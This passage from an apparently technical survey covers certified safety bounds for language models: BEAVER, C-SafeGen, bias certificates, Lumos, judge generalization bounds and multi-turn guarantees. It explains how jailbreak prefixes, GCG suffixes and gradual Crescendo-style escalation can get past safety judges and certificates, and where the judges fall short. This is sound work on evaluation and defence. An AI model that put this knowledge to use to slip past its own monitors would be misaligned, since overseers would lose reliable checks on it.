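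Toxicity classifiers cause a different problem, because a later sentence can lower a text's score. Wadhwa and colleagues make violations irreversible by counting a response as a violation if any beginning of it scores 0.5 or more. This property is stricter than one that scores only the finished text, so a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it also holds for the finished text. An upper bound does not, because some responses may score as toxic partway through but acceptable at the end.

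### Privacy, code security and toxicity

The revised experiments cover five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks has 300 prompts. Every prompt combines a request with a system prompt (instructions that the operator places before the user's message) that encourages violations.

- **Privacy.** The model reads five names with their e-mail addresses and has to supply the address for a sixth name. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the e-mails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and not only if it contains the one requested.
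- **Code security.** The model continues a C or C++ file that breaks off just before an insecure line. The judge is a detector that searches for 64 known insecure patterns.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke offensive text, and a small classifier scores every partial response.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 0.9 and safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9. Otherwise the prompt is undecided. The table shows how many of the 300 prompts were risky.

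| Model | Privacy | Code security | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 103 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 117 | 281 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 120 | 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 155 | 279 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. On the average privacy prompt, each of the five models had a probability of about one half of producing a listed address.

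The number of undecided prompts varied widely by model and property. On privacy, it ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 52 for Qwen2.5-14B. On code, it was 143 for Qwen3-4B, 124 for Gemma and 146 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On toxicity, it was 104 for Qwen3-4B and 133 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only 18 for Gemma because nearly all of Gemma's prompts were risky.

These numbers depend on when the program stops. On code and toxicity, it stopped when no unresolved response had a probability of 0.001 or more, or after 2,500 passes. Partial responses of the same length have a total probability of at most 1, so at most 1,000 of them can reach 0.001 at any length. For responses of up to 32 tokens, the program would need at most 32,000 passes without the 2,500 limit. It averaged about 1,140 passes on code, 540 on toxicity, and 19 on privacy, which had a looser tolerance of 0.01.

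Lowering the tolerance resolves more prompts but requires far more computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the undecided prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126. Most of the newly resolved prompts were safe.

A batch of 300 prompts took an average of 4.7 seconds per prompt on the code task and 4.2 on the toxicity task, with 32 prompts running at once on one data-center processor (two for the largest model). The toxicity classifier took up 73% of the time on its task because it had to score every partial response, about 3,400 per prompt. Using a language model as the judge instead would be much slower.

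### Comparison with sampling

A simpler program can compute the same kind of interval by sampling complete responses at random. Each new response that passes raises the lower bound by its exact probability, and each new one that fails reduces the upper bound. But likely responses are often sampled more than once, and repeats don't narrow the interval. In a small example by Wadhwa and colleagues, sampling ten shell commands took 34 forward passes and produced only four different responses. This gave an interval of 0.45 to 0.93, while BEAVER gave 0.70 to 0.80 after ten forward passes.

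On privacy, sampling reached nearly the same verdicts as BEAVER but needed about 13 times as many passes. The verdicts differed most on toxicity, where, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER found 93 risky and 74 safe prompts in about 175,000 passes, while sampling found 4 risky and 64 safe ones in about 740,000. On code, BEAVER found 97 risky prompts and sampling found 95, but BEAVER found 57 safe ones and sampling only 29.

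This baseline is weaker than ordinary statistical sampling, which counts how many responses satisfy the property and ignores their probabilities. For Qwen3-4B on code, BEAVER used about 1,134 forward passes per prompt and left an average gap of 0.25 between its bounds. The same number of forward passes would generate about 35 responses of 32 tokens, enough for a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval between 0.10 and 0.35 wide, depending on how many satisfy the property. BEAVER's main advantage on this task is therefore certainty rather than precision. On privacy, it is also more precise, because a few addresses account for most of the probability. With 16 forward passes, the average gap for the same model was 0.004, while sampling could generate only one response of the maximum length.

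### Lower bounds on harm alone

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri et al., July 2026) also adds up exact probabilities in a partial tree, but counts only harmful responses. The judge must be irreversible in the same sense, so if it labels the beginning of a response harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, even if the search has missed parts of the tree.

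Such a bound can prove that a model sometimes produces harmful text, but not that the model is safe, because the unexplored part of the tree could contain any amount of more harmful text. BEAVER can prove either because it also keeps track of the responses that pass.

Nazeri and colleagues found lower bounds ranging from zero to about one in a million. With about 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful response at any reported setting, so the Clopper–Pearson lower bound was zero. In one case, their lower bound was 4 in 10 million and the statistical upper bound was 5%, so the true probability could lie anywhere in a range of five orders of magnitude. Still, the search finds examples of harmful responses, which developers can use for further training.

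Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky on the toxicity task, and the other method certified 20. On the code task, BEAVER certified 18 and the other method 13.

One-sided bounds are also useful for measuring how readily a model reproduces its training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of near copies of a passage. There are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens of a 50-token passage, but nearly all of the changed versions are extremely unlikely. The method keeps only the 20 most probable partial responses at each length, which takes about as much compute as sampling 20 responses. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*,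 the resulting lower bound of about 1% captured 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. At that rate, sampling would need about 300 responses for a 95% chance of producing at least one near copy. If every near copy drops out of the top 20 along the way, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative.

### Response length and sampling temperature

BEAVER's experiments stop at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, much less than an ordinary chatbot answer. When later text can't undo a violation, a risky verdict also holds for longer responses. A safe verdict covers only the tokens checked, so a model could receive one even if it opens with two harmless sentences and then gives dangerous advice.

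Longer response limits require much more computation because the number of plausible responses grows exponentially with length. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this growth with a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Training a model to follow instructions can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. If it stayed at 1.2, there would be about 340 plausible responses of 32 tokens and over 80 million of 100 tokens. Yang and colleagues find that the factor often falls as a response continues, so actual growth is probably slower.

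Even short refusals can be hard to certify, because a model can phrase them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They sampled chains and used BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer after each one is safe. In the toxicity test, one model concluded in 301 chains that it should refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as safe after one of these chains and as risky after nine, and left the other 291 undecided. The certificates are exact for each sampled chain, but any claim about all the chains a model might write is statistical.

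Sampling settings change how much computation BEAVER needs as well as the probabilities. The main experiments use the model's raw distribution (a temperature of 1). Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on code.

| Setting | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 | 1,134 |
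| Temperature 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 531 |
| Always the likeliest token | 85 | 215 | 0 | 27 |

An operator should therefore verify the settings that the service uses, which often takes less computation. The last row describes a model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so checking it takes little more than generating that answer once.

### What the judge misses

BEAVER's guarantees are relative to the judge, and the judge's threshold had a moderate effect on the toxicity results. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 243 to 201. But changing the threshold does not necessarily fix a poor judge, and it did little to help the judges that performed near chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

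The code detector comes from *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), which checked it against 50 hand-labelled completions per programming language. The detector caught 79% of the insecure completions, and 96% of the completions it flagged were insecure. A risky verdict is therefore more reliable than a safe one. Suppose BEAVER proves that at least 90% of the responses to a prompt pass the detector. If the detector's 21% miss rate applies to that prompt, the formula from the discussion of judge errors gives a secure share of at least (0.90 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or 87%.

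The miss rate can be far higher on other kinds of flaws. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used pattern-based analyzers for Python. On one benchmark, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of working but insecure programs. With a miss rate of 94.4%, a certified pass rate of 90% would guarantee nothing about security.

Patterns also become less informative when developers optimize against them. Lunghi and colleagues gave the analyzers' warnings to models while they wrote code. On a benchmark built to favour this approach, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The improvement was significant in only two of them when measured with a separate security judge that the team validated against human labels.

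BEAVER makes some of these errors easier to find, because its tree contains responses with their exact probabilities. In the cleaning example, two finished responses make up the entire lower bound of 0.70. A person could read both and correct the judge's verdicts, although this becomes impractical when the probability is spread over thousands of responses.

### All responses to one prompt

BEAVER bounds the probability in the target statement directly, over every possible response, but its perturbation set contains only the original prompt. Changing one token of the prompt can change every probability in the tree, so the old bounds no longer apply and BEAVER has to start again.

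Repeating BEAVER's computation for every altered prompt is practical only for tiny sets. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants with one token replaced, and checking them all at 4.7 seconds each would take 54 days. Smoothing covers a whole set of altered inputs but often guarantees only that a majority of responses pass, whereas BEAVER can prove that 99% pass for a single prompt.

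The wording of a system prompt may greatly affect how many risky prompts BEAVER finds. In the earlier toxicity test, which used one fixed adversarial system prompt, BEAVER found none for Qwen3-4B. With varied system prompts, it found 54 out of 300. The requests also differed between the two tests, so the system prompts may not explain the whole difference.

Wadhwa and colleagues cover many prompts by sampling them. For each task, they combine requests with adversarial system prompts to form a collection of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts, then draw the 300 test prompts from it at random. This gives a distributional guarantee about the share of risky prompts in the collection. For Qwen3-4B, with 95% confidence, BEAVER would certify 45% to 57% of the privacy prompts and 29% to 40% of the code prompts as risky.

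The true share of risky prompts can't be below the lower end of each range, but it could be above the upper end, because undecided prompts may be risky too. For Qwen3-4B on code, 103 of the 300 prompts are risky and 143 are undecided, so the model could fall short of a 90% pass rate on as many as 246.

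## Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

The sampling that extends BEAVER to many prompts can also replace its exact computation. An evaluator chooses a distribution D of prompts, draws prompts from it, collects one response to each and counts the failures. The count bounds the failure rate over all of D, including prompts that never came up:

for a prompt x drawn from D and a response y to x, the probability that y fails the predicate is at most ε.

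This is a distributional guarantee, and it holds with a stated confidence because the sample could be unrepresentative. It covers the average over prompts x drawn from D, rather than every x′ in a perturbation set, as the target statement did. But D can contain prompts that share almost no words, and the evaluator needs only the model's responses.

### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts from D and the judge finds no failures. By the earlier formula for a unanimous sample, the pass rate is at least 0.05^(1/1000), or about 99.7%, with 95% confidence, so the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. In general, if n prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at the same confidence level. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million prompts with no failures.

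An average failure rate of 0.3% can mean that every prompt fails 0.3% of the time, or that 0.3% of prompts fail every time and the rest never fail. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts succeeds on every attempt. A sample with no failures is hardly evidence that no such prompt exists. If a bad prompt has a probability of one in a million under the prompt distribution D, 1,000 draws will miss it 99.9% of the time.

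The bound is useful against an attacker only if the attacker's prompts resemble D. If no prompt is more than c times as likely to come from the attacker as from D, the attacker's success rate is at most cε. With c = 10, the 0.3% bound becomes 3%. If the attacker always sends the one-in-a-million prompt, c is a million, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

### Checking claims during generation

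Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, combine a bound of this kind with a system that corrects a response while the model is writing it. The system works on one claim at a time, which usually means one sentence:

1. The model writes until a full stop or line break becomes likely and the claim has reached a minimum length.
2. A judge reads the prompt and the response so far, and gives a probability to "safe" and to each category of harm.
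3. If "safe" does not lead every category of harm by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and the model writes it again.
4. If too many retries pile up, the system disturbs the model's stored record of the text, for example with random noise, to get a more varied continuation.

Suppose a model has written "Clean the counter with bleach and water" and then adds "For tough stains, mix in ammonia". The system deletes the second sentence and keeps the first. This takes much less computation than starting over. If a response has ten claims and the judge rejects each with probability 20%, only 11% of complete responses pass, so the model would write about 93 claims on average to produce a response that passes. With backtracking, it writes an average of 12.5.

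Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that backtracking does not distort the output, but it is false in general. The theorem is that, without step 4 and assuming that a rejected claim makes every longer response unacceptable, the system produces the same distribution as drawing complete responses until one passes. Suppose a response opens with A or B, equally often, and the judge accepts both. After A every continuation passes, and after B only 10% do. Drawing complete responses gives A 91% of the time, because most responses that open with B fail. Backtracking gives A only 50% of the time, because it keeps any accepted opening. The error in the printed proof is that it double-counts the chance of passing the check.

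The mistake does not affect the risk bound, which holds for any output distribution. But it can leave the system stuck with an opening that nearly always leads to harm.

### Average risk and the risk of one prompt

C-SafeGen scores the risk of a response as 1 minus the judge's probability of "safe". To certify a configuration, the operator runs the system on N calibration prompts, which are prompts set aside for this purpose, and averages the scores. The bound comes from conformal risk control, a family of methods that use held-out data to limit the average loss on future data from the same source. If the average score is R, one upper limit is the value r above R that solves

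R ln(R/r) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − r)) = ln(1/α)/N,

where α is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. The method computes another limit from the binomial distribution and uses the smaller of the two. With 1,000 calibration prompts, an average score of 10% and 95% confidence, the limits are about 12.5% and 12.2%. If every score is zero, the formula above gives the 0.3% of the earlier example.

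As printed, the theorem bounds the risk for a single prompt x with probability 1 − α. But the proof bounds only the average risk over prompts, because it compares the calibration average with the expected risk. Suppose 10% of prompts always get a score of 1 and the others always get 0. The average risk is 10% and the bound is about 12%, but the risk for a new prompt is below the bound only 90% of the time, not 95%. A bound that held for 95% of individual prompts would have to be 100% in this example.

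A companion theorem lets the operator choose among settings, such as different margins for step 3. Trying many settings makes it more likely that one looks safe by luck, so the method divides α among them. To certify an average risk below 10% with 95% confidence, a single setting needs 29 calibration prompts that all score zero, while each of ten settings needs 51.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on requests from AdvBench and a similar collection, JailbreakBench, with suffixes that GCG had optimized against the undefended models. The models were Llama 3.1 versions listed as having 8 and 13 billion parameters. Backtracking had the lowest measured and certified risk of the six methods compared. In a separate test, the measured risk stayed below the 10% limit for every certified configuration. Generating ten responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds per prompt. Backtracking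 took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the judge reused its work on claims it had already accepted.

These results cover a fixed set of attacks on the plain models. An attacker who optimized a suffix against the backtracking system would produce prompts from a different distribution. The size of AdvBench also limits the precision of the bound, since even 520 calibration prompts that all score zero give an upper limit of 0.57%.

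A more basic problem is that the same judge steers the system and scores the result. Suppose every continuation of some response is harmful and the judge misses each one with probability 10%. A system that makes a single attempt would accept harmful text 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, a system that rewrites the claim, making up to ten attempts, would accept harmful text 65% of the time, and the accepted text would get a low risk score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the judge's quality, and that new kinds of queries or attacks may compromise safety. The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *C-SafeGen* described an extension to queries that arrive one after another, but the 2026 version lists this online certification as future work.

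### Bias as a property of pairs

So far, the predicate has applied to one response, but for bias between groups it must apply to a pair of responses. For example, a model might complete a story about a female engineer with "She left the hard problems to her colleagues". The sentence is unremarkable by itself, but it suggests bias if the same prompt about a male engineer yields "He solved the problems nobody else could".

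Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certify such comparisons. A counterfactual prompt set contains prompts that are identical except for a demographic attribute, such as gender or race. It leaves out questions where the attribute should affect the answer, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. The certificate bounds

Pr[B(y₁, …, yₛ) = 0],

where the prompt set is a random draw from D, each yᵢ is the model's response to one of its prompts, and B is a detector that returns 0 if it finds no disparity.

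In the experiments, the prompts in a set always share one random prefix. The prefix comes from one of three distributions:

- **Random tokens.** Every token is a uniform draw from the vocabulary.
- **Mixtures of jailbreaks.** A well-known jailbreak stays in order, with instructions from other jailbreaks inserted at random and a few tokens replaced.
- **Noisy embeddings.** The prefix is the well-known jailbreak with random noise added to its embeddings. This requires access to the model's internals.

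The gender test used 250 sentences about professions, and the race test used 48 stereotypes. Each certificate uses 50 prefixes and has 95% confidence. The nine models, all since superseded, included two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The table shows gender results for five of them, with bounds averaged over the 250 sentences.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Bounds, random tokens | Bounds, jailbreak mixtures |
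|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41.0% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.93 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower bound is 0.025^(1/50), or 0.93, so the best possible certificate is 0.93 to 1. A lower bound near 0.93 therefore reflects the sample size and not a known rate of bias.

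Testing a distribution of prompts can reveal failures that a single fixed prompt rarely triggers. In the GPT-4 row, the model resisted the original jailbreak almost every time, but variations on it produced biased pairs often enough to lower the upper bound to 0.96.

The race results show the opposite. With the original jailbreak, Mistral-7B gave unbiased responses 72.9% of the time, while the average bounds for mixtures were 85% to 99%. GPT-3.5 scored 56.7%, against bounds of 66% to 88%. The original jailbreak is a possible but unlikely draw from the mixture distribution. Most of the random changes apparently weakened it, and an attacker would leave them out. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their specifications describe average behaviour, because the prefixes are not provably the worst ones.

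The detector's errors also affect the bounds. The gender detector agreed with human judgments in 76% of cases, but this figure does not separate missed bias from false alarms. The detector also counted refusals as unbiased, which partly explains the good results for Claude, Llama and GPT-4.

Two responses can also differ for reasons unrelated to the attribute. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that counterfactual tests implicitly treat any difference as an effect of the attribute, and uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. Random sampling alone can have a large effect. Suppose a model writes a disparaging completion 10% of the time, whichever gender the prompt mentions. Exactly one response will then be disparaging in 18% of pairs. A detector that flags those pairs would report an unbiased rate of 82%, even though the model treats both groups alike. Running the same test on two copies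 of one prompt would show how much of the measured bias is sampling noise.

### Specifications as programs

An evaluator who wants to test a different property has to rewrite the sampling code, and a small error there can invalidate the statistics. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, propose a programming language for such specifications. In simplified form, the gender specification looks like this:

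```
estimateProb 0.05 1000 "Clopper-Pearson":
  prefix := randomJailbreak()
  r1 := L(prefix + "Continue the story of a male engineer.")
  r2 := L(prefix + "Continue the story of a female engineer.")
  toEstimate(unbiased(r1, r2))
```

The first line sets the permitted error probability, the number of samples and the statistical method. The indented lines below it take one sample by drawing a prefix, querying the model L twice, and recording whether the pair passes. Lumos runs these lines 1,000 times and computes the interval. To certify another property, the evaluator changes only the indented lines. The language represents the possible prompts as a graph, and the program draws pieces of it at random. For the jailbreak mixtures, the program picks either the instruction or a blank for each optional instruction.

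The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos therefore requires that the judge and other external tools keep no memory between runs and never change their behaviour. A judge violates this requirement if it carries its conversation history from one sample to the next, or if its provider updates it during sampling.

The language also covers models that read images. One set of programs places a car in simulated traffic scenes and asks the model about them, using 200 scenes per certificate. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL-7B was correct with a probability between 0.78 and 0.88 in clear weather and between 0.03 and 0.10 in heavy rain. The right answer was always yes, so the model was too cautious when it was wrong, although the paper calls this a critical safety failure. The results for braking are more worrying. Llava-1.5-7B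 was correct with a probability between 0.19 and 0.30 in clear weather, and in one case it advised driving on towards a barrier.

Another program calls BEAVER on each of 50 random prompts and averages the bounds. Averaged over ten such privacy tests, the bounds on the probability that Qwen3-4B kept e-mail addresses private were 0.52 and 0.76. Judging one sampled response per prompt gave estimates of 0.94 to 0.99. Both methods would estimate the same average if the model sampled in the same way, but Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to the default sampling settings, which only the one-response test used.

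### The case for average guarantees

Certificates based on edits cover only small changes. The average certified radius for smoothed detectors was about two tokens, while a jailbreak prefix can add whole paragraphs, worded in many ways. An edit radius large enough to cover all those prompts would also cover many that mean something else. A distribution can include the jailbreak prompts directly, and an evaluator could also build one from translations, paraphrases or records of real use.

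The evaluator computes a bias certificate once, in one or two minutes, and the model then runs at its normal speed. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the bias paper, objects that smoothing certifies a smoothed model that is orders of magnitude slower than the one people use. It also calls checking for fairness on all inputs "futile", since attacks will always find some biased response. If so, measuring how often the model gives biased responses is more informative than trying to prove that it never does.

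That argument is sound for unmodified models and broad sets of prompts. The Lumos paper goes further and calls statistical certification the strongest attainable guarantee for real deployments. That claim overlooks systems that wrap a model, such as VALID, whose bounds hold for every prompt, and erase-and-check, whose guarantee covers every short addition to any harmful prompt its filter recognizes.

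The choice of distribution also matters more than the size of the sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prefixes. The distribution includes every jailbreak of that length, but a thousand random draws will almost certainly all be harmless gibberish. So the good results for random tokens are compatible with the success of GCG, which searches the same kind of text for the rare strings that work. An average guarantee suits questions about ordinary users or broad, untargeted misuse, but it limits only how common bad prompts are, not whether an attacker who searches for one will find it.

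### Generalization bounds for judges

Statistical guarantees can also apply to the judge. An operator who fine-tunes a judge on labelled responses cannot trust its error rate on those examples, since the judge may have memorized them. Operators usually hold back some examples for testing, which leaves fewer for training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) instead uses all the examples for both training and testing, and adds a penalty for the complexity of what the judge learned.

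The penalty depends on how many bits it takes to write down the change that training made to the judge. A change that fits in b bits is one of at most 2ᵇ possibilities, too few to memorize a large set of labels. A simple version of the bound, for n labelled examples, is

true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / (2n)).

Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula and shrink the change, to about 80 bits in their smallest version for a judge with 8 billion parameters. Under the simple formula, a change of that size gives a penalty at 95% confidence of 19 percentage points with 792 examples and 1 point with 300,567. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, takes at least 800,000 bits on the largest dataset, so the penalty there would be at least 96 points.

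The table shows results for Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the five judges tested. For every judge and dataset, the bound for ordinary LoRA was 100%.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, compressed | Certified limit, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
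| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The limits are close to the measured error on the large datasets, but the certified judge makes more mistakes than the uncertified one. Validating on held-out data is often competitive. In the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, it gave tighter limits once it used about 10% of the data on the two smallest datasets and 1% on Aegis. For example, a judge with a 10% error rate on 79 held-out Egida examples would have a limit of about 20%, well below 36%.

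The certificate limits the judge's total error rate, but correcting a pass rate requires knowing how often the judge misses harmful responses. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 1%. The operator would need a separate bound on the judge's error rate on harmful responses to rule out such a judge.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples and the future responses come from the same source. Changing the model's weights, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of incoming prompts voids the certificate. Adding a retry loop like the one in C-SafeGen also voids it, because the judge then evaluates rewritten text. The base judge must be independent of the labelled examples, so the certificate fails if the judge's original training data included them. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap in their tests.

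Recomputing the certificate for an existing judge takes one pass over labelled examples from the new source. The examples may include jailbreaks, as all those in Egida do, and the limit then covers attacks of the same kind in the same proportions. If attackers later change their methods, the mix of prompts changes too, and the operator may not notice until someone labels a new sample.

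## Certificates for conversations and tool use

A person who talks to a chatbot can read each reply before choosing the next message. If the model refuses to explain how to rob a bank, an attacker can ask for help with a heist novel. If the model agrees to help with the novel, the attacker can ask how the characters would deal with the alarm. Most certificates so far cover one prompt and one response, so they do not limit what an attacker can achieve over ten turns. Agents, which are language models that call software tools and act on the results, have the same problem because each result influences the next action.

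Certifying each message of a recorded conversation separately does not certify the conversation as a whole, for the same reason that token-by-token certificates fail. If an attacker alters the first message, the first reply may change too, and the certificates for later messages would then no longer apply because they were computed for the original history.

When the inputs are numbers, smoothing can handle attackers who adapt. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a program that acts in a series of steps while an attacker alters what it observes. The program adds Gaussian noise to each observation. An adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a bound computed for one simple attacker with a fixed plan also holds for every attacker who adapts. But chat messages are not numbers, and a user can replace a whole message.

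### Multiplying guarantees over turns

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define a worst-case guarantee for conversations. They represent the whole history after each turn by an embedding, called the state, and a judge classifies each state as safe or unsafe. In each turn, the attacker sees the current state and picks any message within ε character edits of a reference message. The model then samples a reply, and the message and reply determine the next state. The k-turn robustness is the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that the conversation stays safe for k turns.

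Let p be the lowest probability that the next state is safe, over all safe states and all permitted messages. Then

k-turn robustness ≥ pᵏ.

The proof holds against adaptive attackers because p is the worst case over all safe states and messages. Whatever the attacker has learned, a conversation that is still safe is in one of those states, so p still applies.

If p is 0.95, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 0.60 after ten turns, 0.36 after twenty and 0.08 after fifty. Raising it to 0.99 over twenty turns requires a p of about 0.9995. By the formula for unanimous samples, establishing that value at 99.9% confidence takes almost 14,000 responses, all safe, for a single state and message.

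No bound better than pᵏ holds in general. Liu and colleagues construct a system in which each turn is safe with probability p, independently of earlier turns and the attacker's actions, so all k turns are safe with probability exactly pᵏ. The bound falls with each added turn unless the guarantee for each turn is certain. For example, if a deterministic filter flags a harmful request, erase-and-check with that filter flags every permitted version of it, however often the attacker tries.

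### Dividing conversations into modes

The product bound can be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst state at every turn. One risky kind of conversation lowers p even for conversations that never come near it. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the safe states into regions called modes. They use one probability for staying safe within each mode and another for staying safe when changing modes. The new bound is the product of these probabilities along the worst path through the modes.

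Suppose a turn about cooking is safe with probability 0.99 and a turn about chemistry with probability 0.90. The product bound for ten turns is 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35. If no permitted message can move a conversation from cooking to chemistry, the mode bound for a conversation about cooking is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. Now suppose one message can move the conversation to chemistry, and the turn in which it does so is safe with probability 0.95. The worst path changes the subject in the first turn, and the mode bound drops to 0.95 × 0.90⁹, or 0.37.

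The paper's numerical example leaves this choice out. It assumes 20 turns with only three changes of mode, a safety probability of 0.98 within modes and 0.7 during changes, and a p of 0.9. The mode bound is then 0.24, twice the product bound of 0.12. But an attacker who can change the mode in every turn lowers the mode bound to 0.7²⁰, which is below 0.1%. The assumed numbers are also inconsistent, because p can be at most 0.7 if some turn is safe with probability 0.7.

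### The persistence condition

Liu and colleagues also claim a gain from a property they call safety persistence. The margin of a safe state is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system has safety persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. The k-turn robustness is then at least βᵏ, which they describe as an improvement on pᵏ whenever β is greater than p.

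By these definitions, β cannot exceed p, because staying safe and keeping the margin is at most as likely as staying safe, and β and p are the lowest values of these two probabilities over all states and messages. Yet in one of the paper's examples, β is 0.98 and p is 0.9, and persistence raises the number of turns with 90% safety from one to five. If β were 0.98, p would be at least 0.98 too, and the product bound would also allow five turns.

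The estimates for Llama 2 are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p. The difference must come from how the two were estimated, and it is well within the sampling error for 100 samples. The procedure sets α so that about 95% of the safe samples keep enough of their margin, so within one set of samples, β should be about 5% below the share of safe replies.

A further theorem combines persistence with modes. Its bound is the mode bound multiplied by β for each change of mode, so it cannot exceed the mode bound when both use the same estimates. Any real gain over pᵏ therefore has to come from the mode structure. In the published results, however, the combined bound is higher after five turns, at 0.36 compared with 0.34 for modes alone.

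### Which numbers are proved

Liu and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded, on 150 harmful requests from AdvBench, allowing up to five character edits per message. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe as a script moved from harmless questions to a harmful request.

| Model | Turns | Reported bound | Product bound | Safe in tests |
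|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 46% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 30% |

The theorems show how to combine per-turn probabilities, which the program estimates by sampling. For each mode, it generates replies to 100 randomly edited prompts and counts the safe ones. The theorems require probabilities for the worst state and the worst permitted message, and an average over random edits does not bound either. The reported bounds are therefore estimates of how safely the models respond to prompts with random typing errors.

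The modes must also cover every safe state. Liu and colleagues built them by clustering 500 harmless conversations and set each cluster's radius at the 90th percentile of its members' distances, which leaves out the most unusual members. They acknowledge that an attack may lead to states that no mode covers. Embeddings also mainly reflect topic, as shown earlier, so one mode may contain both a refusal to discuss lock picking and a tutorial on it.

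The measured safety was higher than the reported bound in every test, but neither attack adapted to the model's replies. One made random edits, and the other followed fixed scripts, such as questions that lead from home improvement to picking a lock. The scripts imitate Crescendo, which escalates gradually and does adapt. According to Liu and colleagues, the original Crescendo almost always succeeds against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. Under their scripted version, GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of ten-turn conversations.

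They state that the formal guarantee covers only small edits, not attacks like Crescendo. If edits are limited to five characters, an attacker can misspell "lock" but can't ask a different question. The guarantee therefore excludes the main advantage an attacker gains from reading the replies, which is choosing what to ask next. Their framework would work for a larger set of messages only if someone could certify a single turn against that set.

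### Harm spread over several replies

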